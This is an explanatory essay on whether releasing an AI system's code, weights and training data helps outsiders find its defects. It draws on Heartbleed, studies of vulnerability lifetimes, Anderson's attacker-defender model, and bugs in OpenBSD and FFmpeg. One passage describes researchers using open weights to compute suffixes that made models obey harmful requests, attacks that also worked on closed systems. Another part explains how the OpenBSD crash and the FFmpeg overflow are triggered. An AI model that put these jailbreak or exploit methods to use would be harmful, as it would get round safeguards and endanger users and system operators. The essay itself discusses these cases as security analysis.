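# Does publishing the code of an AI system make its defects detectable?

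## What is published when an AI system is opened

Opening an AI system means publishing some or all of its parts so that people outside the organization that built it can run, study and change it. Supporters often argue that this makes AI safer because anyone can then look for faults. The argument comes from ordinary software, where the "many-eyes claim" holds that if enough people look at published code, someone will find every bug quickly. Opponents reply that published programs have carried serious faults for years while anyone was free to read them, so publishing an advanced AI system would not guarantee that anyone finds its faults. Both sides tend to treat "publishing the code" as a single act, but with an AI system it can mean several different things, and what an outsider could find depends heavily on which of them the developer has done.

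### Code and weights

Programmers write an ordinary program line by line in human-readable text, called source code. A payroll program, for example, computes tax by a rule that somebody typed in, and a person who doubts the result can find that line and read it.

Most of today's AI systems are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through long chains of multiplications and additions. The source code that people write for them can be short, and a few hundred lines are enough to run a language model. This code specifies the order of the multiplications. A second program, the training code, sets the numbers to multiply by, which are called weights. It runs an example from the training data through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. For a language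 model, the examples are stretches of text and the desired output is the next token, which is a word or part of one.

A model's weights are hard for people to read. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation, quoted in TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, described a weights file as "a stream of data with a bunch of commas in it". The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, contrasts large language models with the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Humans programmed the kernel, developers can read it, and anyone can reliably rebuild the running program from its source. According to the OSI's question-and-answer page *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, large language models develop their behavior in ways that are often unpredictable, and even their creators struggle to repeat a training run.

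A toy example makes the gap visible. Suppose a bank publishes the code of a very small network that decides on loans:

```
score  = a × income + b × debt + c
answer = "lend" if score > 0, otherwise "refuse"
```

A reader now knows exactly how the system computes. Suppose an applicant earns 50 and owes 20 (in thousands). If training produces a = 1, b = −2 and c = 0, the score is 50 − 40 = 10 and the bank lends. If training produces b = −3 instead, the score is −10 and the bank refuses. With b = +1, the system would favor people for being in debt, which the bank would surely want to correct. The published code would be identical in all three cases.

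If the bank also publishes a, b and c, anyone can settle the question by doing the arithmetic and looking at the sign of b. This quickly stops working as networks grow. A real network passes the results of thousands of such sums into further sums, layer after layer, with a non-linear step in between, so the effect of any one weight depends on many others. Researchers have tools for examining these internal computations, but the tools give a partial picture. Running a large model on a question is still the dependable way to learn how it will answer.

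### What each part lets an outsider do

A developer can release five things, separately or together.

| Part | What it is | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | The program that loads the weights and computes an output | Read how the system computes; run it, given the weights |
| Training code | The programs that prepare the data and set the weights | Check the procedure for mistakes; train a similar system on other data |
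| Weights | The numbers that training produced | Run the model privately, examine its internal computations, train it further |
| Training data | The examples behind the weights | Search for the origin of a behavior; retrain from scratch, given the training code and enough computers |
| Records of the training run | Logs, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved along the way) | See at what stage of training a behavior appeared |

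A person with black-box access, such as a customer of a commercial chatbot, can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. White-box access also allows a person to inspect the weights and internal computations. Full access means having the source code, weights and training data, along with the means to run and alter the system. A developer can also publish code but withhold the data, as X did with its recommendation system. Outsiders can then read some of the rules but cannot reproduce the decisions.

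The most common kind of open release today is the open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, often without the training data or training code. Clubic's *Open source ou open weights* counts most of the large model families as open-weight, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss, and cites a November 2026 catalogue in which 310 of 648 language models had open weights. For example, the French company Mistral released the one trillion weights of Mistral Large 4 in October 2026. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the license lets people train the model further and use it commercially, but they need a separate agreement to offer it to others as a service. The article also mentions that every example in the model's documentation runs it on eight graphics processors. Few of the people who are allowed to download the model therefore have the hardware to use it.

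Someone looking for faults can observe a lot about a model's behavior from the weights alone. Anyone with a copy can ask the model millions of questions without permission and watch its internal computations while it answers. Explaining a fault is harder. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the example of a model that overuses the word "delve". The habit may come from a large share of formal Nigerian English in the training text, but outsiders without that text can only make educated guesses. The paper compares the problem to working out a cake's ingredients and baking method from the finished cake. Outsiders can also try to fix a fault by training the model further, but if it lies in the original data or the design, Nobel and colleagues expect them to end up asking the developer to deal with it, much as customers of a closed model would.

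K2 Horizon, a family of six language models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, is at the other end of the range. *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026) lists what the institute released besides the weights: the pre-training data, the training logs, checkpoints from every stage, all the code for training and evaluation, and the pipelines that built the data. The institute announced the models on 3 September 2026, and CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* reported that day that the data was part of the release. A day later, *K2 Horizon* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that the license was in order but the promised training data was still missing. Xing's paper, which counts the data among the released material, is from mid-November. Anyone who relied on the announcement in early September would have wrongly believed that outsiders already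 had full access.

A published training corpus can also be too large for anyone to read. Four of the K2 Horizon models share a training corpus of 22 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of three quarters of a word per token, one person reading nonstop at 250 words a minute would need about 125,000 years to finish it. People instead search such a corpus with programs, so they need some idea of what they are looking for.

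Some published training data also comes from models that are not fully open. Ai2, an American research institute, publishes the data for its Olmo models, and Ai2's *Olmo 3* claims that the model can be traced all the way back to that data. But the essay *Open and Shut*, which praises Olmo as an open model, points out that the Olmo team generated some of the mathematics text with Qwen, whose training data is not public, and took some reasoning examples from GPT-4, which is completely closed. A reader can inspect all of these generated texts, but if one carries over a quirk of the model that wrote it, the reader can't trace the quirk's origin in the published files.

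### The Open Source Initiative's definition

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative (OSI) published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, which requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must provide the weights, the complete source code for training and running the system, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. This description, which the OSI calls data information, must cover where the data came from, how the developer selected, labeled and filtered it, and where to get any part that is public or for sale. Releasing only the weights doesn't qualify. When volunteers tried the definition on existing models, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked components or had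 incompatible legal terms. The OSI says these results are not certifications.

The dispute is over whether developers must publish the training data. The definition asks for a description of the data and a list of sources but, as Clubic notes, does not oblige the developer to publish the dataset. The OSI is stricter on its question-and-answer page, where it says that developers must share any training data that is legally open. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, called the definition terrible. Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, argues that a neural network's training data is its source code, because the data is how the model gets programmed, so a definition that permits secret data makes no sense. Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, objects that the public cannot reproduce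 a system without its training sets, and says the OSI dropped the requirement to publish them because no existing system could have met it. The claim that no system could have met it is doubtful if OLMo and Pythia count, since their makers did publish data. Kühn also admits that he doesn't yet know whether freely licensed data is the only acceptable answer.

The OSI responds that some data cannot legally be shared. Hospitals may train a model on patient records, for example, but may not release the records. It also argues that requiring all data to be published would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Schneier concedes that this argument has some merit, but proposes calling systems that withhold training data "open weights" rather than open source.

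On the narrower question of finding defects, the critics seem to have the stronger argument, partly because of what the Open Source Initiative (OSI) itself says. The OSI based its requirements on the form in which a developer would prefer to *modify* a model, and people adapt models every day without the original data. But finding a defect requires studying the model, and the OSI concedes that training data is important for study and that openly shareable data gives users the best way to do it. A system can therefore qualify as "open source" while someone looking for defects still lacks the data that would explain a fault.

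Amanda Brock, who heads the British organization OpenUK, told FOSS Force (2025) that her group avoids the term "open source AI" wherever possible and prefers to define openness for each component. Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* likewise treats openness as a gradient, so a system can have open weights but closed data.

### Kinds of defect, and what "detectable" means

A defect is any property of a system that its makers or users would want corrected if they knew about it. There are four quite different kinds of defect.

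A bug is a mistake in a program that makes it do something its author didn't intend. For example, a calendar program that treats every fourth year as a leap year will wrongly include 29 February 2100. An unintended consequence is a harmful result of a program that does what it was written or trained to do. For example, a navigation app can correctly find the fastest route and, by doing so, send lorries past a primary school.

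A vulnerability is a defect that an adversary can exploit by choosing the input. For example, if a ticket machine recognizes coins only by weight and diameter, someone can cheat it with metal washers that match a coin in both. A planted defect, or backdoor, is one that somebody added on purpose and concealed, such as a secret code that the programmer of a gym's door lock adds for himself.

These kinds of defect overlap. The gym code, for example, is also a vulnerability that anyone who learns it can exploit. Neural networks complicate the distinction between a bug and an unintended consequence in particular. A wrong line in the training code is an ordinary bug, and a careful reader can find it. But if the training code ran as intended and the model still gives harmful answers, there is no wrong line to find, and someone who checks the code for one will wrongly conclude that the model has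 no defect.

"Detectable" is just as ambiguous. A defect is detectable in principle if some procedure could find it, in practice if someone with realistic skill and money would find it, and in time if they would find it before it does harm. The calendar bug is easily detectable in all three senses. Checking the dates up to 2100 would expose it, an attentive programmer with a reason to open the file would spot it, and there are still decades left to find it.

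A language model may give a dangerous answer to some unknown question. In principle, someone could find the question by putting every possible input to the model and reading the replies, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10<sup>50</sup> possible inputs of just ten tokens, so nobody will ever finish. This search needs only black-box access, so the defect is detectable in principle whether or not the developer publishes anything. The case for publication therefore has to rest on the other two senses of "detectable". Either the weights, code and data make the search much easier, or publication brings in capable people who would not otherwise have looked, and who must then find the defect soon enough. For open weights there may be little time, since a developer who learns of a defect after release can publish a corrected model but cannot recall the copies others already hold.

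## The argument from ordinary software, and the replies to it

The many-eyes claim is true only if publishing code attracts capable people and they find the defects soon enough. The American programmer Eric Raymond made the claim in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, an essay published as a book in 1999: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He named it Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux kernel. His more careful version is that a large enough group of testers and co-developers will quickly characterize almost every problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone.

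The careful version applies mainly to problems that somebody has already run into. For example, a user reports that her printer has stopped working, and one of a thousand readers of the code knows at once which line caused the failure. According to Raymond's essay, Torvalds considered finding a problem harder than understanding it. With many vulnerabilities, an ordinary user has nothing to report, because the program works correctly until an adversary sends it an input that no honest user would send.

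In December 2023, the venture capitalist Martin Casado applied the claim to AI in a statement for a US Senate forum on AI risk, *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (Casado, 2023). He compares open source to peer review. He writes that "thousands, if not millions, of eyes" go over every line, so the community rapidly finds and closes any gap, whereas vulnerabilities in closed systems may go undiscovered for long periods. He concludes that open scrutiny makes overbearing regulation unnecessary. That conclusion requires scrutiny to work nearly every time, since a lawmaker who drops a safety rule because of it has no other safeguard. Casado also asserts that the industry has "solved" the problem of explaining how AI models reach their answers, but he offers no evidence for this, and it was not true.

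### The argument in steps

The reply to Casado runs as follows.

1. Published programs have kept serious defects for years while anyone could read them.
2. An advanced AI system is at least as hard to check as those programs.
3. Publishing a system does not make it easier to understand.

So publishing an advanced AI system does not guarantee that anyone will find its defects.

A single defect missed in published code shows that publication doesn't guarantee detection. People who use this argument often go on to claim that publication helps little, or that open systems are no safer than closed ones. These stronger claims need different evidence. The first requires knowing how many defects publication has helped people find, and the second requires counting the defects missed in closed systems too.

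Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) reach a version of the modest conclusion in *Unethical Research*, which describes how somebody might set out to build a malevolent AI and lists closed source code among the conditions that would help. They consider published software more secure than closed software. They also say that wider access to an AI system's code would arguably give more chances to prevent or fix problems, because people who want to repair software have historically outnumbered people who want to do damage with it. But they say that publication is not sufficient for security, and that criminals often find new vulnerabilities despite great defensive effort.

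### Heartbleed

The best-known evidence for step 1 is Heartbleed, a vulnerability in OpenSSL. OpenSSL is a free library that websites, mail servers and many other programs use to encrypt their connections. In 2011 Robin Seggelmann, a doctoral student in Münster, wrote an addition to OpenSSL that lets two computers check whether their connection is still working. One computer sends a short text and states its length, and the other sends the same text back.

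Seggelmann's code copied as many characters as the sender claimed to have sent, without checking how many had arrived. If someone sent the four letters "bird" and claimed to have sent 500, the server answered with "bird" and the next 496 characters in its memory. A single request could extract up to 64 kilobytes. The attacker could not choose which part of the memory came back, but it might include passwords or the private key the server uses to prove its identity.

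Stephen Henson, one of OpenSSL's four core developers, reviewed the addition, overlooked the mistake and put the code into the public repository on 31 December 2011. The first release with the flaw followed on 14 March 2012. Neel Mehta of Google's security team reported it on 1 April 2014, and engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently at about the same time. OpenSSL released a corrected version on 7 April, in which the main change was a comparison between two lengths. By then the flaw had been in public code for two years and three months, and about 17 percent of the internet's secure web servers, around half a million, were open to attack.

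Mehta later said that he had been auditing the code line by line, which he could do because OpenSSL publishes it. Codenomicon's engineers were improving a tool that sends malformed messages to running programs, which works just as well when a program's code is secret. So publication helped Mehta find the bug but made little or no difference to Codenomicon.

Hardly anyone was paid to look. Steve Marquess, who handled the project's money, wrote after the disclosure that donations usually came to about $2,000 a year and that only one person worked on OpenSSL full time. Jim Zemlin, then head of the Linux Foundation, said of the large open-source vulnerabilities of 2014 that "the eyeballs weren't really looking". A defender of Linus's law can use this as an excuse, since the law applies only when there are *enough* eyeballs. But if the discovery of the bug is the only sign that there were enough,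 the law can never be proved wrong, and it can't help anyone decide today whether to trust a program.

It is also hard to say whether the discovery came in time. The thefts firmly tied to Heartbleed happened after the disclosure. Somebody took the social insurance numbers of 900 taxpayers from Canada's tax agency on 8 April, the day after the disclosure, and about a week after it hackers broke into an American hospital chain and stole 4.5 million patient records. Some researchers found what looked like traces of attacks from months before the disclosure in old server logs, but a harmless scanning program could have left them. Many administrators were also slow to install the corrected version. More than 300,000 public web servers were still vulnerable in June 2014, and a search in July 2019 found 91,000 vulnerable devices.

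Heartbleed refutes the claim that publishing code guarantees quick discovery of defects, but it is weak evidence that open programs are no safer than closed ones. Microsoft's closed TLS library didn't contain the bug, but neither did GnuTLS or Mozilla's library, whose code is published.

### How long vulnerabilities last

Two years is rather short for a bug to last. One in the published code of OpenBSD, another operating system, lasted 27 years. Estimating how long bugs typically last requires a large sample. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) collected 5,914 vulnerabilities from 11 well-known open-source projects.

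Such studies rely on a project's version history, which records and dates every change to its code. A vulnerability's lifetime runs from the change that introduced it to the change that removed it. The removal is easier to find, because developers often note which change fixed which vulnerability. Finding the change that introduced it can take an expert a lot of work. Alexopoulos and colleagues therefore use a rule of thumb to estimate the starting date from the fix and the project's history. The estimate can be far off for a single vulnerability, but the errors largely cancel out over a large sample. They checked the rule against 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins people had already traced.

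The average lifetime was about four years. It was about two for Chromium, the code underneath Google's Chrome browser, and about seven for OpenSSL, so Heartbleed was found relatively quickly for an OpenSSL flaw. Both projects publish their code, so publication can't explain the gap. Google's money and staff may partly explain it, and the age of the code probably does too, since lifetimes closely follow the general age of a project's code.

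The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution. With an average of four years, about half of the vulnerabilities would be gone after 2.8 years and about 8 percent would remain after ten. Under this distribution, a vulnerability that has survived five years in public code has the same expected remaining lifetime as one introduced yesterday. Fuzzers, which feed software malformed inputs to make it fail, did not significantly shorten the lifetimes of memory errors, the kind of defect they are best known for catching.

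These averages depend a good deal on method. When a catalogue entry covers several related mistakes, Alexopoulos and colleagues count from the oldest one. For example, they date an entry about Linux's Bluetooth drivers from the first of five faulty changes made over eight years. An earlier study by Li and Paxson estimated only a lower bound, and its lifetimes differ from theirs by an order of magnitude. Lifetimes are also measured up to the repair, so the records don't show whether an attacker found the flaw much earlier and kept quiet.

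Other counts give similar results. In a table on codeblog (2016), 556 security flaws in the Linux kernel had an average lifetime of roughly five years. The 34 high-severity flaws lasted 6.4 years on average and the 186 low-severity flaws lasted 5.0, so readers did not seem to find the dangerous ones sooner. (The two critical flaws lasted 3.3 years, but two are too few to draw a conclusion from.) In another large study, *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, half of the vulnerabilities went unfixed for more than a year.

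Ordinary bugs are fixed sooner. In *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, Qu (2026) measured how long bugs lasted in Linux using the "Fixes" tag, which developers can add to a repair to name the change that caused the problem. A bug's lifetime is the time between that change and the repair. Across 125,183 bugs, the average lifetime was 2.1 years and the median 0.7, while 13.5 percent lasted longer than five years. Only 158 of these bugs had a number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so the figures mostly describe bugs in general and don't contradict the longer lifetimes above.

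One of the older bugs dates from August 2006, when a developer removed a line to stop the kernel's network filter from freezing. The change made the filter lose track of how many parts of the program were using a certain record, so the kernel never freed the memory. The developer who fixed the bug in August 2025 had to run a particular test script in a loop for about twenty minutes to see the problem, and Qu suggests that nobody had done so in nineteen years. Anyone could have read the faulty lines during that time, but they look harmless unless the reader thinks of one special case.

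All these figures leave out bugs that nobody has found yet. Suppose a developer introduces three bugs in the same year, and people find them after one, three and twenty years. A researcher in year five would see only the first two and report an average lifetime of two years, when the true average is eight. Qu warns about this problem, because a bug introduced in 2022 cannot have a ten-year lifetime in 2026. The oldest bug in the set is listed at 20.7 years, but it may be older, because the version history only starts in April 2005.

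A researcher can also overestimate the average. When Qu looked only at repairs made in 2025, the average rose to 2.8 years, because that year's repairs included many very old bugs.

In the same analysis, the share of bugs found within a year rises from 0 percent for those introduced in 2010 to 69 percent for those introduced in 2022. Qu credits better testing tools and more reviewers. The trend deserves some suspicion, because it is hard to believe that kernel developers fixed no bugs from 2010 within a year. More likely, they rarely used the tag back then, so the program could not find the quick fixes. Even over the whole period, only about 28 percent of the changes that mention a fix carry the tag.

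Step 1 clearly holds, then, but the bugs' lifetimes don't show that publication helps little. Most of the tagged kernel bugs were fixed fairly quickly, and outsiders who could read the code may have helped. How much they helped is unclear, because in 30 percent of cases the person who introduced the bug also fixed it. In a follow-up for Pebblebed, the venture firm that published the analysis, the same author identifies 117 "super-reviewers" who catch bugs nearly twice as fast as everyone else, which suggests that who reviews the code matters a great deal. Robert Glass also argued against Linus's law in *Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering* (2003). He wrote that, according to research on code review, two to four reviewers are useful and each further one adds much less.

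Some evidence does suggest that more users and readers find more bugs. In 2020, Idan Amit and Dror Feitelson compared popular and less popular projects from the same companies and found that Google's popular projects had a 27 percent higher rate of bug fixes. This interpretation assumes that Google writes both with equal care. Popular projects may also have more bugs to fix because they attract more new features.

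None of this evidence compares open programs with closed ones. Outsiders can measure how long defects last only where they can read the version history, and closed projects rarely publish theirs.

### Does openness help attackers as much as defenders?

Without such a comparison, people have argued from theory. The usual case for secrecy is that it slows attackers down, and even some defenders of transparency agree. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) say the idea is technically correct, because an attacker must first work out how a hidden system functions, but they object to relying on secrecy. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher system must remain secure even if the enemy steals its design, and Hall and colleagues add that decades of experience have linked secrecy to weaker designs. They also repeat a point from Bruce Schneier,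 the critic of the open-source AI definition, that openness improves security only if people actually study the code and developers fix the bugs promptly.

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, proposed a model in 2002 in which opening a program helps attackers and defenders equally, so that the two effects cancel. It starts with a program that contains many defects. Defect number *i* has a rate *e<sub>i</sub>*, the chance that an hour of testing will uncover it. After *t* hours of testing, the chance that defect *i* is still there is exp(−*e<sub>i</sub>t*). An attacker who now starts looking will succeed at the rate

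```
R(t) = sum over all defects of  e_i × exp(−e_i × t)  ≈  K / t
```

where K is a constant that depends on the program. The approximation on the right holds when there are many defects and their rates are spread evenly over many orders of magnitude. Testers have then already removed the easy ones, and the very obscure ones hardly help the attacker, so the defects that matter are always those that take about *t* hours to find.

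Now suppose that keeping the code secret makes every defect λ times harder to find, for testers and attackers alike. Then *t* hours of testing do only as much as *t*/λ hours would have done in the open, which leaves λ times as much for an attacker to find. But each hour of the attacker's work is also worth only 1/λ as much:

```
R(t) ≈ (1/λ) × K / (t/λ) = K / t
```

Suppose K = 2, λ = 4 and the system has had 1,000 hours of testing. With the code published, the attacker's success rate is 2/1,000 per hour, or one success in 500 hours. With the code secret, the same testing is equivalent to 250 hours with the code. An attacker who had the code would succeed once in 125 hours, but an attacker without it takes four times as long, which is again 500 hours.

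The result depends on assumptions that can fail. If publication makes defenders *d* times as effective and attackers *a* times as effective, the attacker's rate becomes (*a*/*d*) × K/*t*. In the example, attackers might gain only a factor of two because they were already good at analysing programs without the source code, while defenders gain a factor of four. The attacker then needs 1,000 hours, and publication has made the program safer. If hardly any defenders examine the code, as with OpenSSL, publication can make the program less safe.

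The timing of publication also matters. If the company tests in secret for 1,000 hours and then publishes the code, attackers get the full benefit at once, while the earlier testing counts for only 250 hours of open testing. On the day of publication, attackers need 125 hours instead of 500. The defenders must test in the open for another 750 hours to bring that figure back to 500. Much the same happens when a developer tests a model privately and then releases its weights.

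The balance can also be quite different for a single defect. With the same numbers, suppose an hour of closed testing has a one in 100,000 chance of finding a very obscure defect. After 1,000 hours the defect is almost certainly still there whether the code is open or closed, and publication has made it nearly four times easier to exploit. If the chance were one in 200 per closed hour, the defect would almost certainly be gone from the open code. Publication therefore helps remove moderately hidden defects, but it is a bad choice when the main worry is one extremely well-hidden defect that could do enormous harm.

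Finally, the argument from ordinary software depends on defects being fixed once they are found. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) consider this roughly true of ordinary software, where patches are fairly easy to write, usually work and often install themselves. Drawing on earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, they argue that openness often favors defenders of such software, partly because attackers would probably have found the flaws anyway. With AI models, they expect the balance to shift toward attackers, because developers may not be able to tell what causes a failure and their fixes tend to be partial. Users may also have a reason to refuse a fix. A software patch protects the person who installs it, but a safety update to an image generator may remove the ability to produce nude art, and users who want that ability will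 keep the old version. Seger and colleagues call this conclusion tentative, and the balance will differ from model to model.

### Checking an AI system

Step 2 is the claim that an advanced AI system is at least as hard to check as an ordinary program. People sometimes support it with Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. According to the theorem, if some programs have a certain behavioral property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for *all* programs whether they have it.

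For the proof, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever reveal a certain password. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P, discards whatever P prints, and then prints the password. The new program reveals the password only if P eventually stops. So the checker could tell whether any given program ever stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

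The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but it is still possible to prove things about a particular program. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof that the code of seL4, a small operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines, meets its specification. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that nobody can verify an advanced AI system. It also applies to published and secret programs alike, so it can't show whether publication helps.

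It doesn't even apply directly to a neural network that accepts inputs of limited length. Such a network has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle one could check them all, but as with the 10<sup>50</sup> ten-token inputs mentioned earlier, there can be far too many to check in practice. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues found a cleverer way to check some small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. They could prove, for instance, that a network would never report the way as clear when another aircraft was close and coming straight toward the one it was advising.

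Katz's team could do this because the networks were tiny, with 300 artificial neurons each, and because they could write the desired property as a formula about distances and angles. For language models, the second condition seems harder to meet than the first. Nobody knows how to write a formula that separates harmful answers from harmless ones, so there is nothing to prove. Chatbot developers have some examples of good and bad answers and a rough idea of what they want, but no specification like the one seL4's developers had.

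Another difficulty, according to Seger and colleagues, is that new abilities can appear unexpectedly in larger models, and users sometimes discover others months after a release. Some abilities appear only after further training, so an evaluator has to examine many possible variants of a model as well as the published one. Step 2 therefore seems right for today's large models because of their size and the lack of a specification, and Rice's theorem adds very little support.

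### What publication adds for AI

Step 3, that publication does not make a system easier to understand, is true if "understand" means reading. A weights file is just as unreadable after its release. But an outsider can do more with published weights than read them. For example, Seger and colleagues report that researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to compute strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests when added to the end of those requests. They used the weights to work out how to change a string to make it work better. The strings also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights were secret.

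In this case, publication led directly to the discovery of a vulnerability, even though nobody understood the models much better than before. It also gave anyone who could repeat the calculation a working attack on closed systems. To cover those systems, Anderson's model would have to include the effect of someone else's decision to publish.

The usual argument is that openness catches bugs in ordinary software and should therefore do the same for AI. Seger and colleagues think openness helps less with discrete bugs, such as a leak of user data or a faulty login, because developers can get much of the benefit without releasing the model, by paying outsiders who report problems. They expect openness to help more with complex safety problems, where nobody knows in advance what to look for. A large and varied group of people is more likely to stumble on these problems, and they need the weights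 to test what further training brings out.

This is plausible, though the paper does not measure it. The closest thing to a measurement is a trial in which OpenAI offered $20,000 worth of prizes for reports of safety problems with ChatGPT. The more than 1,500 submissions revealed few problems that OpenAI's own testers had not already noticed. The participants had only black-box access, so perhaps they would have found more with the weights. Or perhaps a large crowd of amateurs does not add much to a smaller group of professionals, as Glass would have expected. The Swiss voting system is a counterexample from ordinary software, since outsiders found flaws in its published code that appointed reviewers had missed.

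Outside researchers also cannot always make full use of a model's weights. Seger and colleagues note that these researchers sometimes lack the computers to run highly capable models, and that in 2023 the methods for studying a model's internal computations were not yet ready for the largest ones. They conclude that developers should not openly release some highly capable models, at least at first, and should instead give selected researchers and auditors the access they need. A person can thus believe that openness is especially good at revealing complex safety problems and still oppose it because they think attackers would gain more.

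Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, gives a different reason for involving outsiders, which is that they have less invested in whether the system is safe. Developers get plenty of objective feedback about what their system can do, such as whether it wins a game. They get much less about whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. If developers do tend to be too optimistic, an outsider's view would correct their beliefs about safety more than their beliefs about performance. On this account, even a small number of outsiders could help.

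But Bostrom also separates several things that a developer could be open about: source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He considers openness about safety techniques and goals plausibly good in the long run, but worries more about openness about code and science because it lets competitors catch up. Suppose that a leading developer discovers a control problem that would take six months to fix. With a long lead, it can stop and fix the problem. If rivals have the same code and are only weeks behind, stopping would let a competitor who may be less careful take the lead. So publication could make a defect easier to find but make the developer who finds it less willing to wait for the repair. Laboratories that build on the same published code may also all inherit the same flaw.

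## A bug that stayed in OpenBSD's published code for 27 years

OpenBSD is a free operating system that often runs firewalls and routers. It is best known for its security, and all of its code is public, so it should be one of the best cases for Linus's law. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its language model Claude Mythos Preview had found a bug in code that OpenBSD's developers added in 1998. An attacker could use the bug to crash any OpenBSD machine that answered ordinary internet connections.

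OpenBSD's developers have since fixed the bug. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that it consists of two mistakes, each harmless without the other.

### Two harmless mistakes

Computers number the data they send over the internet so that the receiver can report what has arrived. Under the original rules, the receiver could report only what had arrived before the first gap. If packets 1 and 2 arrived, 3 got lost and 4 to 10 arrived, the receiver could confirm only 1 and 2, and the sender had to send 4 to 10 again along with 3. Selective acknowledgement, which engineers proposed in 1996, lets the receiver also confirm 4 to 10, so the sender repeats only packet 3.

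The sender has to remember what is missing, so OpenBSD keeps a list of gaps. Suppose it has sent bytes 1 to 20, and the other computer has confirmed 1 to 10 and 15 to 20. The list contains one gap, from 11 to 14. When the next confirmation arrives, OpenBSD goes through the list and shrinks or deletes any gap that the newly confirmed range covers. If the range starts beyond the highest byte confirmed so far (20 in this example), there must be a new gap in between, and OpenBSD adds it to the end of the list.

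The first mistake was that OpenBSD checked whether the end of a confirmed range was plausible, but not the start. This is usually harmless, because confirming bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as confirming bytes 1 to 10.

The second mistake occurs when a range deletes the only gap on the list and also adds a new one. The deletion empties the list, but OpenBSD still tries to attach the new gap to the last entry, which no longer exists, and the machine crashes. This looks impossible to trigger, because the range must start at or before 11 to delete the gap and after 20 to add a new one, and no ordinary number does both.

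### How one number can be both smaller and larger

The numbers in these messages run from 0 to about 4.3 billion and then start again from 0. A larger number therefore doesn't always belong to a later byte, so OpenBSD needs another way to determine which of two numbers comes first.

Suppose there are only 32 numbers, from 0 to 31, arranged in a circle. To compare two of them, the program counts the steps forward from the first to the second. If there are 15 steps or fewer, it treats the second number as later. If there are 16 or more, it treats the second number as earlier. So 2 counts as later than 30, because it is four steps ahead. The method works as long as the two numbers are less than half a circle apart, which they always are in legitimate traffic.

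Now suppose somebody sends a confirmation that starts at 30.

```
from 11 to 30:  19 steps forward, or 13 back  →  30 counts as before 11
from 20 to 30:  10 steps forward              →  30 counts as after 20
```

Both conditions hold because of an integer overflow, in which the result of a calculation does not fit in the space available and comes out as a different number. OpenBSD therefore deletes its only gap, tries to add another and crashes. A check on the start of the range would have prevented the crash, since OpenBSD had never sent a byte 30.

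### Why readers and random tests miss such bugs

A person reading this code would find a reason to accept each part of it. The method of comparing numbers is correct for every pair that legitimate traffic produces, the missing check seems to make no difference, and the crash seems impossible to reach. The reader has to doubt all three at once to see the bug.

Random testing is also a poor way to find the bug. In the small example, 9 of the 32 possible starting numbers satisfy both conditions, and 9 is the distance from 11 to 20. The same rule applies to the numbers OpenBSD actually uses, so if the distance is 10,000 bytes, a random starting number satisfies both conditions about once in 430,000 tries. A try only counts if the tester has first set up a connection with a single gap in it.

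Fuzzers work in much this way. They try huge numbers of random or randomly altered inputs and watch for crashes. FFmpeg, a library that many video services use, is one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world, yet Mythos Preview found a vulnerability that had been in it for 16 years.

FFmpeg's bug occurs when a number it uses to mark missing data also turns up as a real value. In the video format H.264, each picture consists of one or more slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each small block of the picture belongs to. An entry can be at most 65,535, and FFmpeg uses that number to mean "no slice yet". Real videos have a handful of slices per picture, but an attacker can build a picture with 65,536. Since the numbering starts at 0, the last slice gets the number 65,535. At the edge of the picture, FFmpeg then mistakes a nonexistent block for part of that slice, writes a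 few bytes where it shouldn't and crashes. Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to do anything worse with this bug.

The choice of 65,535 dates from 2003, but it created a vulnerability only when developers reorganized the code in 2010. To find the vulnerability, a reviewer needed to know about the seven-year-old choice and to imagine a picture that no camera would produce.

The better fuzzers keep any input that makes the program run a new part of its code, and then alter that input further. That wouldn't have helped much with FFmpeg, because the same lines run for slice 3 as for slice 65,535. The fuzzer gets no sign that it is getting closer, so it would have to produce more than 65,000 valid slices in one picture by luck. Fuzzers also detect few errors that don't cause a crash, such as a login page that lets people in without a password.

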